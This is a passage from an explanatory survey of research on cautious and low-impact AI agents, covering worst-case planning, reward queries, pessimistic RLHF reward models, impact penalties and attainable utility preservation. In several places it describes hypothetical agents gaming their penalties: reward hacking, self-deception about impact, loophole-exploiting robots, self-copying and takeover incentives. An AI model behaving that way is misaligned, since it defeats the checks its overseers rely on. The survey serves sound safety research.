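The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps closely enough for a familiar route to exist. The researchers expected the right choice to vary with the situation. They also found that taking the worst weights separately for each cell was more reliable than taking them once for a whole route, because no single set of weights in a limited sample is likely to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain.

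### Asking instead of assuming the worst

A cautious agent gives up less if it can ask questions and rule out candidate utility functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the designer's single proxy with a series of small choices between reward functions. In the paper's example, Alice is designing a flight-booking assistant and would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight on a test list, a $7 nonstop, and never notices that her reward ignores whether a flight is overnight. Inverse reward design can infer from her final reward that the $7 flight is the best, but not how she ranks the rest. The new method therefore asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight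 is the best on the list, but her answer reveals how much she dislikes flying overnight.

The method chooses the question it expects to reveal the most about the true reward. Tests with simulated users used lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and a 10-by-10 grid containing objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did. But the method can't learn the value of a feature missing from the training environment, so it would not have helped with the lava. It also plans with the average reward, so it isn't cautious about anything unfamiliar.

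Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, combined cautious planning with questions to the user across batches of environments. The agent identified the true reward exactly after 10 to 30 answers from simulated users. The earlier method, using a single environment, came close after about 50 questions but never identified it exactly. When each new batch introduced unfamiliar features, Liampas's agent needed about 40 answers.

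Liampas also compared two forms of caution. One used the worst reward among 10 or 100 samples, and the other subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Subtracting the variance once gave the best balance between reward and certainty. While the agent was still unsure, both forms of caution greatly reduced its reward. With 100 samples, or with the variance multiplied by 100, it preferred to stay near its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and points out that an extreme penalty on variance could even favour a harmful action if the agent was certain how much reward it would bring.

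In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the agent knows its task and the reward for it, but does not know which parts of the world it may alter. It sorts features into *free* ones that it may change, *locked* ones that it must not change, and *unknown* ones, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise. A *safely-optimal policy* is the best one that changes only free features. The candidate utility functions differ only in what they forbid, so they all measure success on the same scale.

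In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch in another room. The quickest route dirties a carpet. Other routes require it to move a box or open a door. If the user has not mentioned any of these, the robot may have to take a very long detour, or there may be no safe policy at all. It could ask about everything, but that would be tedious for the user. The algorithm therefore first discards features that no optimal plan would change, whatever the answers turned out to be, such as a box in a corner. From the rest, it selects a question about at most $k$ features by minimax regret. If $c$ is the set of features that the user really does allow the robot to change, and $u(q,c)$ is the value of the best safe policy after the user answers question $q$, the largest regret of asking $q$ is

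$$\text{MR}(q)=\max_{q',\,c}\bigl[u(q',c)-u(q,c)\bigr],$$

where $q'$ is any other question of the same size.

Suppose the safe detour takes 20 steps, crossing the carpet takes 5, and going through the door takes 12. The robot may ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door was free, so it walks 20 steps when asking about the door would have let it walk 12, for a regret of 8. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet was free, for a regret of 15. It should ask about the carpet because the worst-case regret is smaller.

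Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6-by-6 grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found the same questions as an exhaustive search, in less time. A simpler greedy method did about as well on very short questions, but fell behind when there were many more relevant carpets than the robot could ask about. Poor questions made the robot slower but never unsafe, because it still changed only what it had permission to change. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers a robot with no safe policy to start from. The goal is to find one with as few questions as possible, or to prove that none exists. Both methods depend on a list of features that covers everything the user cares about, because the robot won't ask before changing something the list leaves out, such as whether the cat is indoors.

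### Handing over to a mentor

Grid worlds have few states, so an agent can often list everything that might go wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent for worlds of any complexity, in which the same situation may never recur. The agent is uncertain about how the world works, including the reward each course of action will bring. A world model in which some event leads to zero reward has the same effect on the agent's choices as a utility function that assigns the event very low utility.

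The agent ranks its world models by how strongly it believes in them and keeps the most probable ones until together they account for more than a chosen share of its belief, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those models. If $\mathcal{M}^{\alpha}$ is the set that covers a share $\alpha$, and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in model $\nu$, the policy is

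$$\arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\alpha}} V^{\pi}_{\nu}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ adds less probable models to the set and makes the agent more pessimistic.

An agent this cautious would rarely try anything, so it has a mentor, either a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it randomly draws a world model and a model of the mentor, in proportion to the probability it assigns to each, and works out how well the mentor would do. If the result beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, it lets the mentor choose the action. It also defers to the mentor whenever its own worst-case value is zero, so it asks for help when it would otherwise do nothing.

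Cohen and Hutter proved that in the long run the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor chooses each action by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns a half, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

They also proved a safety result, for any event $E$ that is not too complex for the agent's models to represent. If $E$ has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the one to cause it. To see why, take the true world model and construct a twin that is identical except that after $E$ all rewards are zero forever. Until $E$ happens, the two make the same predictions, so no evidence can lower the agent's belief in the twin relative to the true model. If $\alpha$ is high enough to keep the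 twin in the set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or calls the mentor. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the agent's initial belief in the true model and $c_E$ is its belief in the twin as a fraction of that.

The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it, but the required pessimism can be extreme. If $w(\mu)$ is 0.1 and $c_E$ is 0.01, $\alpha$ must be 99.999% to keep the risk below 1%. The designers can reduce the pessimism required by letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with more confidence in the true model.

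The result applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent also won't do something wonderful until the mentor has done it first. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and the general version of the agent requires far too much computation to run. Cohen and Hutter also mention Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst possible result in a simpler setting did more harm than good.

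### Pessimism in training language models

Developers of language models use a milder form of the same idea. Their proxy is the *reward model*, a learned model of human preference. During training, a penalty keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. Developers can also train several reward models and compare their scores to detect errors. They can then average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average.

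Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three are versions of one formula. Imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution of possible rewards $r$ towards bad ones, but pays more the further it moves from what the reward models support. If $\tau$ sets the price, the adversary can lower the score of an answer to

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/\tau}\bigr].$$

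Suppose that eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 10 and two give it 0. When $\tau$ is very large, the formula yields roughly the average, 8. It gives about 5.9 at $\tau = 5$ and about 1.6 at $\tau = 1$, and it approaches the lowest score, 0, as $\tau$ approaches zero. Subtracting the variance divided by $2\tau$ from the average gives the same result if the scores are normally distributed, and otherwise only approximates it. Here the variance is 16, so at $\tau = 0.5$ the approximation gives −8, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

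These rules need reward models whose disagreement tracks their errors. With only five models, the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%. Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein et al., who found that taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than averaging when the models were too few or too similar. Reward models can also share a mistake, in which case even the lowest score is too high.

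Other researchers have tried to get this protection with fewer drawbacks. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model, and proves that its adversarial method is less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic, and reports that this prevents reward hacking without a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour.

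Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism on problems with known answers. A small language model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model picked one. Generating more answers raises the chance of finding a good one, but also of finding a bad one that the reward model scores highly. To measure how unfamiliar an answer was, the researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. They lowered an answer's score when the network's predictions for it were poor. They trained this network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly with the best number of candidate answers and with 512.

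| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. In a separate GSM8K test, accuracy at 512 candidates rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% when the penalty made up 80% of the score, then fell to 79.8% when it made up the whole score. On the other two sets, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer. That works when the language model's typical answers are reasonably good, but it misses unusual answers that are better.

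## Measuring impact with a large set of utility functions

Averaging and worst-case planning both use the candidate utility functions to rank outcomes, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein use a large set of utility functions to measure how much difference the agent makes. Their agent tries to do a small task while leaving the expected value of every function in the set about where it would have been anyway, rather than trying to raise any of them. If the true utility is in the set, the agent should not expect to lower it by much.

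### A capped goal and a penalty

The agent maximises

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ scores the task, $R$ is the impact penalty, and $\mu$ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The task score has to be bounded. Suppose $u$ is the number of paperclips made, $\mu$ is 1,000, and seizing the world's steel has an $R$ of one million. The penalty is then one billion, so seizing the steel scores higher than doing nothing if it yields more than a billion paperclips. Raising $\mu$ only raises the number of paperclips required. If $u$ instead runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for delivering a hundred paperclips by Friday, no plan can gain more than 1 over doing nothing. If doing nothing has an $R$ of zero, the agent then rejects every plan whose $R$ is above $1/\mu$.

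Armstrong and Levinstein add that a score close to the maximum should be fairly easy to reach. The score $n/(n+10^{12})$, where $n$ is the number of paperclips, never exceeds 1 but does not meet this condition, because a hundred paperclips score almost 0 and a score of 1/2 requires a trillion.

An agent with a capped goal can still have a reason to do too much. Arbital suggests that the Sorcerer's Apprentice's brooms may keep overfilling the cauldron to be as certain as possible that it is full. If the maximum score is 1, raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the agent's expected score. To deter the overfilling, the penalty for flooding the house has to be larger than that gain.

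### The world in which nobody switched the agent on

The penalty compares the world with the agent to a baseline world in which it was never turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein give that baseline a definite probability by imagining that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ is the event that it doesn't. The designers can make $X$ almost certain, because the agent only needs to estimate what the world would be like *given* $\neg X$, however unlikely that is. They can also seal the agent in a box so that nobody outside knows whether it is on. Any difference between the two worlds then comes from the agent's decisions, not from people learning that it exists.

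If the signal failed, the designers would probably try again. The baseline world would then contain the agent, so an agent could do a great deal and still match it. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and suggest adapting other proposals to make the agent ignore later attempts to turn it on.

The baseline can be a bad outcome. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. If an asteroid would have hit the Earth without the agent, the low-impact result is that the asteroid still hits.

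Naiff and Goel point out that a simpler baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, would give the agent a reason to undo changes made by other people. Comparing with inaction avoids this but can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent cancels the effects of its own work. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI cures cancer and then keeps the annual death rate at its old level by other means. Experiments in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* produced offsetting with an inaction baseline. Naiff and Goel observe that some offsetting is desirable, since a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. Reversing an old change is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

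### Comparing expected utilities

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a large set of utility functions and $\mathcal{F}$ a large set of facts that could hold whether or not the agent is on. One version of the penalty is

$$R=\max_{u'\in\mathcal{U},\;\mathcal{S}\subset\mathcal{F}}\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}(u'\mid \mathcal{S}\cup X)-\mathbb{E}(u'\mid \mathcal{S}\cup\neg X)\,\bigr|.$$

For each utility function $u'$ and each collection of background facts $\mathcal{S}$, the agent calculates the expected utility if it is on and if it is off. The penalty is the largest gap between the two. An agent therefore has low impact if learning that it is on barely changes how well you expect the world to do, by any utility function in the set.

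Take the widget robot again, with three utility functions on a scale from 0 to 1 and, for now, no background facts.

| Expected utility | Robot off | Works carefully | Floods the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Workers' comfort | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Low electricity use | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| **Largest difference ($R$)** | 0 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Suppose careful work earns a task score of 0.9, flooding the floor to open the shorter route earns 1, and standing still earns 0. At $\mu = 1$, the robot's total is 0.88 for careful work, 0.10 for flooding the floor and 0 for standing still, so it works carefully. The designers only had to include a function that values a clean floor in the set, without telling the robot to value a clean floor more than widgets.

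The penalty discourages large benefits as strongly as large harms, so the agent doesn't need to know which changes are good. In the earlier example, the true utility of action A was either 1,010 or −990, and the two errors cancelled in the average. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains both versions and doing nothing is worth 0 under each, A has an $R$ of 1,010. An agent with a capped task score and a $\mu$ of 1 doesn't take A. It would also refuse an action certain to be worth 1,010.

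Conditioning on background facts makes it possible to detect effects that cancel out on average. Suppose the robot's motors heat the building, which raises workers' comfort by 0.3 on cold days and lowers it by 0.3 on hot ones. If the two kinds of day are equally likely, expected comfort stays at 0.60. Once the agent takes "today is cold" as given, expected comfort changes by 0.3. But the formula doesn't weight the facts by how likely they are, so an improbable combination of facts can determine the whole penalty.

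Because the formula uses expected values, it mostly ignores effects that the agent cannot predict. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that this should count as low impact, since many minor events could have swung the result. One concern, raised on Arbital, is that a penalty on foreseeable effects alone might let an agent release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A utility function that counts total victims would detect this, even if no single person's risk changed much.

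As with minimax regret, the result depends on how the designers scale the functions.

### Tracking billions of variables instead

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a penalty that doesn't use utilities. The designers list millions or billions of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ stands for the values of all these variables in world $w$, the penalty is

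$$R=\max_{w}\bigl|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\bigr|.$$

The designers can choose variables that matter to no one, because they hope an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The definitions can also be rough. For example, "the signal on this wire" can stand in for the stock exchange, even in worlds where the exchange has closed. An AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the penalty has to stop it from gaining that control.

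Taken literally, this formula works poorly with many variables. Imagine a thousand independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 50% chance of "yes". If the AI raises each chance to 60%, it has changed the world systematically, but even the most likely combination has a probability of only about $10^{-222}$. The formula compares whole combinations, so $R$ is practically zero. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work too, and Naiff and Goel's restatement compares the values of the variables directly.

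In either version, the agent calculates $R$ from its own beliefs, so it might lower the penalty without lowering its impact by changing how it forms those beliefs. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an agent committed to low impact should want to keep its future self committed too, but they don't find this fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think the incentive for an agent to fool itself about its impact is stronger than the incentive for ordinary reward tampering, where an agent interferes with its own reward signal, because the self-fooled agent can still achieve real goals in the world.

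### Finding the right weight for the penalty

An agent that changes nothing is useless, so the designers need a way to make it do useful work. The most obvious way is to start with a very large $\mu$, at which the agent does nothing, and lower $\mu$ until the agent does something helpful. This works well in the factory example. The robot stands still when $\mu$ is above 45, works carefully when $\mu$ is between 45 and about 0.11, and floods the floor only when $\mu$ is lower still.

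But the safe range may not exist. Suppose the first working robot attracts wide attention. People write about it, invest in its makers and change their plans, which shifts a fourth utility function by 0.85 however the robot does its job. Careful work now has an $R$ of 0.85, and the flood still has 0.90. At $\mu = 1.2$, both plans score below zero and the robot does nothing. At $\mu = 1.1$, careful work scores −0.035 and the flood scores 0.01, so the robot goes straight from doing nothing to flooding the floor. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers could lower $\mu$ a million times with no result, then cause a disaster with the next reduction. Naiff and Goel add that if the agent can foresee long-term effects that the designers can't, the designers may not notice they have left the safe range.

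Even when a penalty works, it can reduce useful activity. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied AI agents, built on language models, that do favours for other teams' agents, some of which harm a third team that isn't present. A penalty on such harm cut the share of risky favours that caused damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same 7 percentage points.

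Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically while the agent works. Their penalty measures how far an action's scores from a panel of overseers differ from those of a safe default action. After each step, the weight $\lambda$, which plays the part of $\mu$, changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designers will accept, $\eta$ is a step size, and in the simplest case $\ell_t$ is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it didn't. With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 0.3, one harmful action raises the weight by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one failure. In a test on 300 coding tasks with these settings, the rate of harm was 5.0%. The method needs a default action that is always safe, and someone has to observe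 the harm. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after something has gone wrong, which is too late if the first failure is irreparable.

### Allowing one kind of impact

Designers often know what benefit they want from an agent, even if they can't list every harm. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting the agent's message to its operators from the penalty. If the agent is off, a random generator sends a message in its place, so any message $O$ has some chance of appearing whether the agent is on or off. The agent then calculates its impact conditional on $O$.

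Suppose the agent sends the recipe for a cancer drug. Its impact is measured against a world where the generator happened to print the same recipe. Patients recover in both worlds, so their recovery doesn't count as impact. If the agent also copied itself onto an outside computer, that would count, because it would happen in only one of the worlds. The method penalizes other routes to influence but does not make the message itself safe, and a recipe for a poison would be just as exempt.

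A narrower exemption covers only a result that could have happened by luck. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. A year later, the designers announce whether the chosen stock did best. The AI has to keep its impact low given that announcement, so if its stock did best, the world should look much like one in which a random pick did best. A random pick would be the best stock one time in a thousand, and the AI makes that result much more likely. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump".

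Exempting every consequence of completing the task would allow too much. In Arbital's example, an AI told to paint all cars pink uses paint made of self-replicating machines, which go on to consume other things. The paint causes both the spread of the machines and people noticing that their cars are pink. Telling the acceptable consequence from the other may require the knowledge of human values that low impact was supposed to make unnecessary.

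### Two agents and an asteroid

Armstrong had proposed another approach in 2015, in a post titled *high impact from low impact*. In its example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a laser could deflect it if given the right coordinates. A single low-impact AI wouldn't help, because saving the planet is an enormous impact. So the designers build two AIs, which the later paper calls Alice and Bob. Alice's task is to give the correct x-coordinate, and she measures her impact on the assumption that Bob is off. Without a correct y-coordinate the laser will miss, so her answer changes almost nothing and she gives it. Bob reasons the same way about the y-coordinate, so the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

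The trick also works for yes-or-no questions. The designers pick a second, unimportant question that people can't answer and that is equally likely to have either answer. Alice reports whether the two questions have the same answer, and Bob answers the unimportant one. People need both reports to work out the answer to the important question, because neither report alone gives any information about it.

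Readers of Armstrong's post quickly found weaknesses. Alice might think the y-coordinate could reach the laser some other way, in which case her answer could have a large effect. Her assumption also distorts her view of other harms, because if she expects the asteroid to strike, a scheme that would ruin people afterwards seems to have little impact. One reader imagined her paying for more computers with a Ponzi scheme, sold only to people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid hit.

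In a follow-up, *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong identified what he called a critical flaw. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. The robot would satisfy her goal, since she considers only the first case. As a tentative fix, he suggested penalising Alice if a hypothetical superintelligence could tell from her output that whether Bob was on or off mattered to it. The 2017 paper describes a similar difficulty with letting an agent extend its own concept of low impact to new situations. "Nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if he is on" counts as low impact in the only case Alice considers. This concept looks artificial, but Armstrong and Levinstein knew of no easy way to exclude others like it. *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, another of Armstrong's posts,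 tried to exclude them by restricting the agent to variables that don't split into natural parts more sensitive to whether the other agent is on.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the coordinates would be safe. Commenting on Armstrong's 2017 post *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, she argued that a system that only does mathematics could solve the problem safely if it had a formal model of the laser and asteroid. Without one, the AI has to work out the physics itself, and its "correct" coordinate might affect the world in unintended ways.

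The laser scheme works because each agent measures its impact separately, but separate measurement can be dangerous in other settings. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing that it fails when each of two AIs is ready to take over the other's work. Each calculates that if it did nothing, the other would do almost exactly the same job, so each finds its own impact close to zero, however much the two do together. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making such agents indifferent to one another's existence, but they call this a patch for one particular problem.

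### Which utility functions belong in the set

Armstrong later raised a more basic objection to measuring impact in the abstract. His example is an AI with four possible outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light, and the fourth starts a nuclear war. Nobody would call this a low-impact AI. If the fourth output only turned on a yellow light, the AI would seem harmless. But a utility function could give 100 points if no yellow light comes on in the room during the next hour, and an astronomically large negative score if one does. Under that function, turning on the yellow light has an enormous impact and starting the war has little.

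Suppose $\mathcal{U}$ contains every utility function that scores outcomes between 0 and 1. One of these is a silly function that gives 1 to worlds in which the yellow light came on and 0 to all others. If the light would otherwise have stayed off, turning it on has an $R$ of 1, the highest possible, and so does starting the war. When $\mu$ is above 1, the agent does nothing. When $\mu$ is below 1, every action with a definite effect carries the same penalty, so the agent picks whichever does most for its task, even if that means starting the war.

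Less artificial functions cause similar trouble. Under a benevolent utility function that heavily discounts the future, any delay in improving the world is a disaster, so a cautious AI would score badly for failing to take over at once. Physical change isn't a neutral standard either. Every action is irreversible in its details, and a robot that crosses a room permanently alters the air currents. A penalty that protects vases and ignores air currents already reflects what people care about. Armstrong concluded that designers have to put some human values into the set of utility functions, and he doubted that abstract definitions of corrigibility could work without them either.

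Other researchers mostly accepted the formal argument but thought it less important than Armstrong did. One pointed out that software researchers get decent results on problems that have no fully general solution. The same researcher argued that an AI with concepts like ours would probably not take the yellow-light function seriously. Informal reasoning could justify confidence in this, though not to within one chance in a billion. Armstrong replied that calling the function unreasonable supports his point, because designers then need at least a partial account of which functions are reasonable.

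The same researcher applied this optimism to corrigibility but not to impact measures. He suspected, without proof, that no impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and leave the agent useful all at once. If people had cared above all about being better than machines at Go, then AlphaGo, which beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe, and a measure independent of human values couldn't have identified it as one. Another reply was to measure how much an action changes the agent's *ability* to satisfy each utility function, which is the idea behind attainable utility preservation (AUP).

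Armstrong and Levinstein propose including only some utility functions. In a footnote to the 2017 paper, they suggest having the AI, or another superintelligence, select a class that probably contains the utility functions people have or might have. The designers would add a variety of others, in case of weaknesses nobody had thought of, and remove any that depend directly on whether the AI is on. This rules out the yellow-light function only if the selection is good, and it relies on a powerful AI to make that selection honestly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that also penalises expected changes across a set of auxiliary utilities. Its proofs don't require any specific set, so the builders still have to choose one that registers the harms people care about.

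The choice may still be easier than specifying the true utility. Armstrong noted that people with very different moral and political views would agree that a robot shouldn't smash vases needlessly but doesn't need to worry about air currents. Naiff and Goel make the same point with Gandhi and Hitler, who would have disagreed about whether invading Poland was good but agreed that it was a major event. They also argue that an impact measure can tolerate more errors than a utility function. It has to be accurate mainly for small changes, since an agent that avoids large ones doesn't need to know exactly how large they are. It can include things nobody values for their own sake, such as the presence of the moon, if losing them would affect things people do value. And overestimating an impact usually only makes the agent somewhat less useful.

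When people disagree about how serious a change is, Naiff and Goel suggest using the highest estimate. Taking the maximum over $\mathcal{U}$ has the same effect, but it also lets a single function stop the agent. If the set includes the values of someone who regards every machine-made widget as a grave wrong, the widget robot cannot make any widgets.

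## Preserving the ability to achieve other goals

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty measures how much an agent changes the *expected* value of each utility function. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) measures how much an action changes what the agent *could* achieve if it pursued each function from then on. Draining a parked car's tank leaves the car where it is, but its driver can no longer reach most of the places that were within range.

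This helps with Armstrong's yellow light. Turning the light on ruins the goal of keeping it off but hardly affects the agent's ability to achieve anything else, while a nuclear war would change its ability to achieve almost every goal. AUP adds up the changes across goals instead of taking the largest, so the war counts for far more, as long as few of the goals concern the light.

### The penalty and how an agent learns it

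Turner and colleagues give the agent an ordinary reward function $R$ and a finite set of *auxiliary reward functions* $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which it uses only to measure its impact. The agent must also have an action $\varnothing$ that does nothing. The Q-value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is what the agent could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then devoted itself entirely to $R_i$. The penalty for an action is

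$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

The absolute value makes gains in ability count as well as losses, a choice that affects whether the agent resists being switched off. Since the size of a reward is arbitrary, the agent divides the penalty by its total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals,

$$\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing),$$

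and maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}=R-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}},$$

where each term is calculated for the current state and action. The weight $\lambda$ roughly expresses how strongly the designers suspect that $R$ is wrong. Doubling every auxiliary reward doubles both the penalty and the scale, so the scaled penalty stays the same. But multiplying only one auxiliary reward by 100 gives that goal 100 times as much weight relative to the others. This version of the scale requires positive auxiliary rewards. Designers can instead divide the penalty by the penalty for a mild reference action.

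The agent can learn all these values together. After each step from $s$ to $s'$, it

1. moves its estimate of $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{R_i}(s',a')$, for every auxiliary reward;
2. calculates $R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)$ from its current estimates;
3. updates its estimate of $Q_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)$ in the same way, with $R_{\text{AUP}}$ as the reward.

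Turner and colleagues proved that these estimates converge under the usual conditions for this kind of learning. The auxiliary Q-values converge first, so the penalty stops changing and the agent then learns from a stable reward.

Take the widget robot, whose output rises from 1 widget an hour to 1.1 if it knocks over the shelf of paint. Give it two auxiliary goals, one that pays 1 for every hour with a clean floor and one that pays 1 for every pallet stacked. The shorter route raises the number of pallets it could stack from 1 an hour to 1.1 as well. At a discount factor of 0.9, the true Q-values are:

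| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing this hour | Make widgets carefully | Knock over the shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Pallets stacked | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The pallet values are equal because a robot devoted to pallets could always knock the shelf over an hour later.

Let $\lambda$ be 3 and $\alpha$ be 0.5, and suppose the robot has learned everything except that spilt paint ruins the floor. It knocks the shelf over for the first time. The clean-floor goal gives a reward of 0, with no reward expected afterwards, so its estimate for knocking over the shelf falls halfway to 0, from 10 to 5. The pallet estimate stays at 9.9. The penalty is now |5 − 10| + |9.9 − 9.9| = 5 and the scale is 19.9, so the hour's reward is 1.1 − 3 × 5/19.9, or about 0.35. The robot can then make 1.1 widgets an hour without further penalty, which adds 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, for a total of about 10.25.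 Careful work is worth only 10, so the robot would spill the paint again. After enough spills, the clean-floor estimate approaches 0, the penalty approaches 10, and the total approaches 9.49, which is less than 10, so the robot leaves the shelf alone.

An agent that learns this way has to cause the damage during training, so it needs a simulator or somewhere harmless to practise. But an agent with an accurate model of the world can calculate the penalty without causing any.

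The robot incurs the penalty once but collects the extra output every hour, so $\lambda$ has to reflect how much the agent values the future. In this example, any $\lambda$ above about 2 protects the floor, but at a discount factor of 0.996, the extra tenth of a widget an hour is worth 25, and $\lambda$ would have to exceed 52. Turner and colleagues used a default $\lambda$ of 0.67 in tests where the task gave a single reward of 1.

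### Why random goals might protect the right one

A person had to think of the goals about clean floors and pallets, but Turner and colleagues found, surprisingly, that random auxiliary goals also worked. They created each goal by giving every state of a small grid world a random reward between 0 and 1. Preserving the ability to achieve as few as five of these goals was enough to prevent side effects, even though the goals contained no information about what the designers wanted.

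The proposed explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal usually comes with the ability to achieve others, even unrelated ones. For example, someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly, and breaking a machine interferes with every goal that depends on it. An action that damages the unknown true goal will therefore probably change the attainable value of some goals in a random sample, so an agent that avoids such changes will probably avoid damaging the true goal too. Turner and colleagues argue that if attainable values were unrelated, they would have had to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

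A simple model shows how five random goals can be enough. Suppose an agent can go to any state and stay there, and each random goal values the states independently. If an action puts half the states out of reach, each goal has an even chance of losing its best state. The chance that at least one of five goals loses its best state is $1-(1/2)^5$, or about 97%. Breaking a vase can put half the states out of reach, because a state describes the whole world and half the possible descriptions include an intact vase.

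Permanently scratching a vase also reduces an agent's ability to achieve some randomly chosen goals. A penalty based on such goals can therefore detect irreversible changes, but not whether people care about them. The penalty for losing a given fraction of states also shrinks as the number of states grows. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the highest of $n$ rewards averages $n/(n+1)$. Losing half of 4 states lowers this average from 0.80 to 0.67, but losing half of 1,024 lowers it only from 0.9990 to 0.9981, because one of the remaining 512 is almost certain to be nearly as good. This calculation ignores travel time, which makes nearby states matter more to an agent that discounts future rewards.

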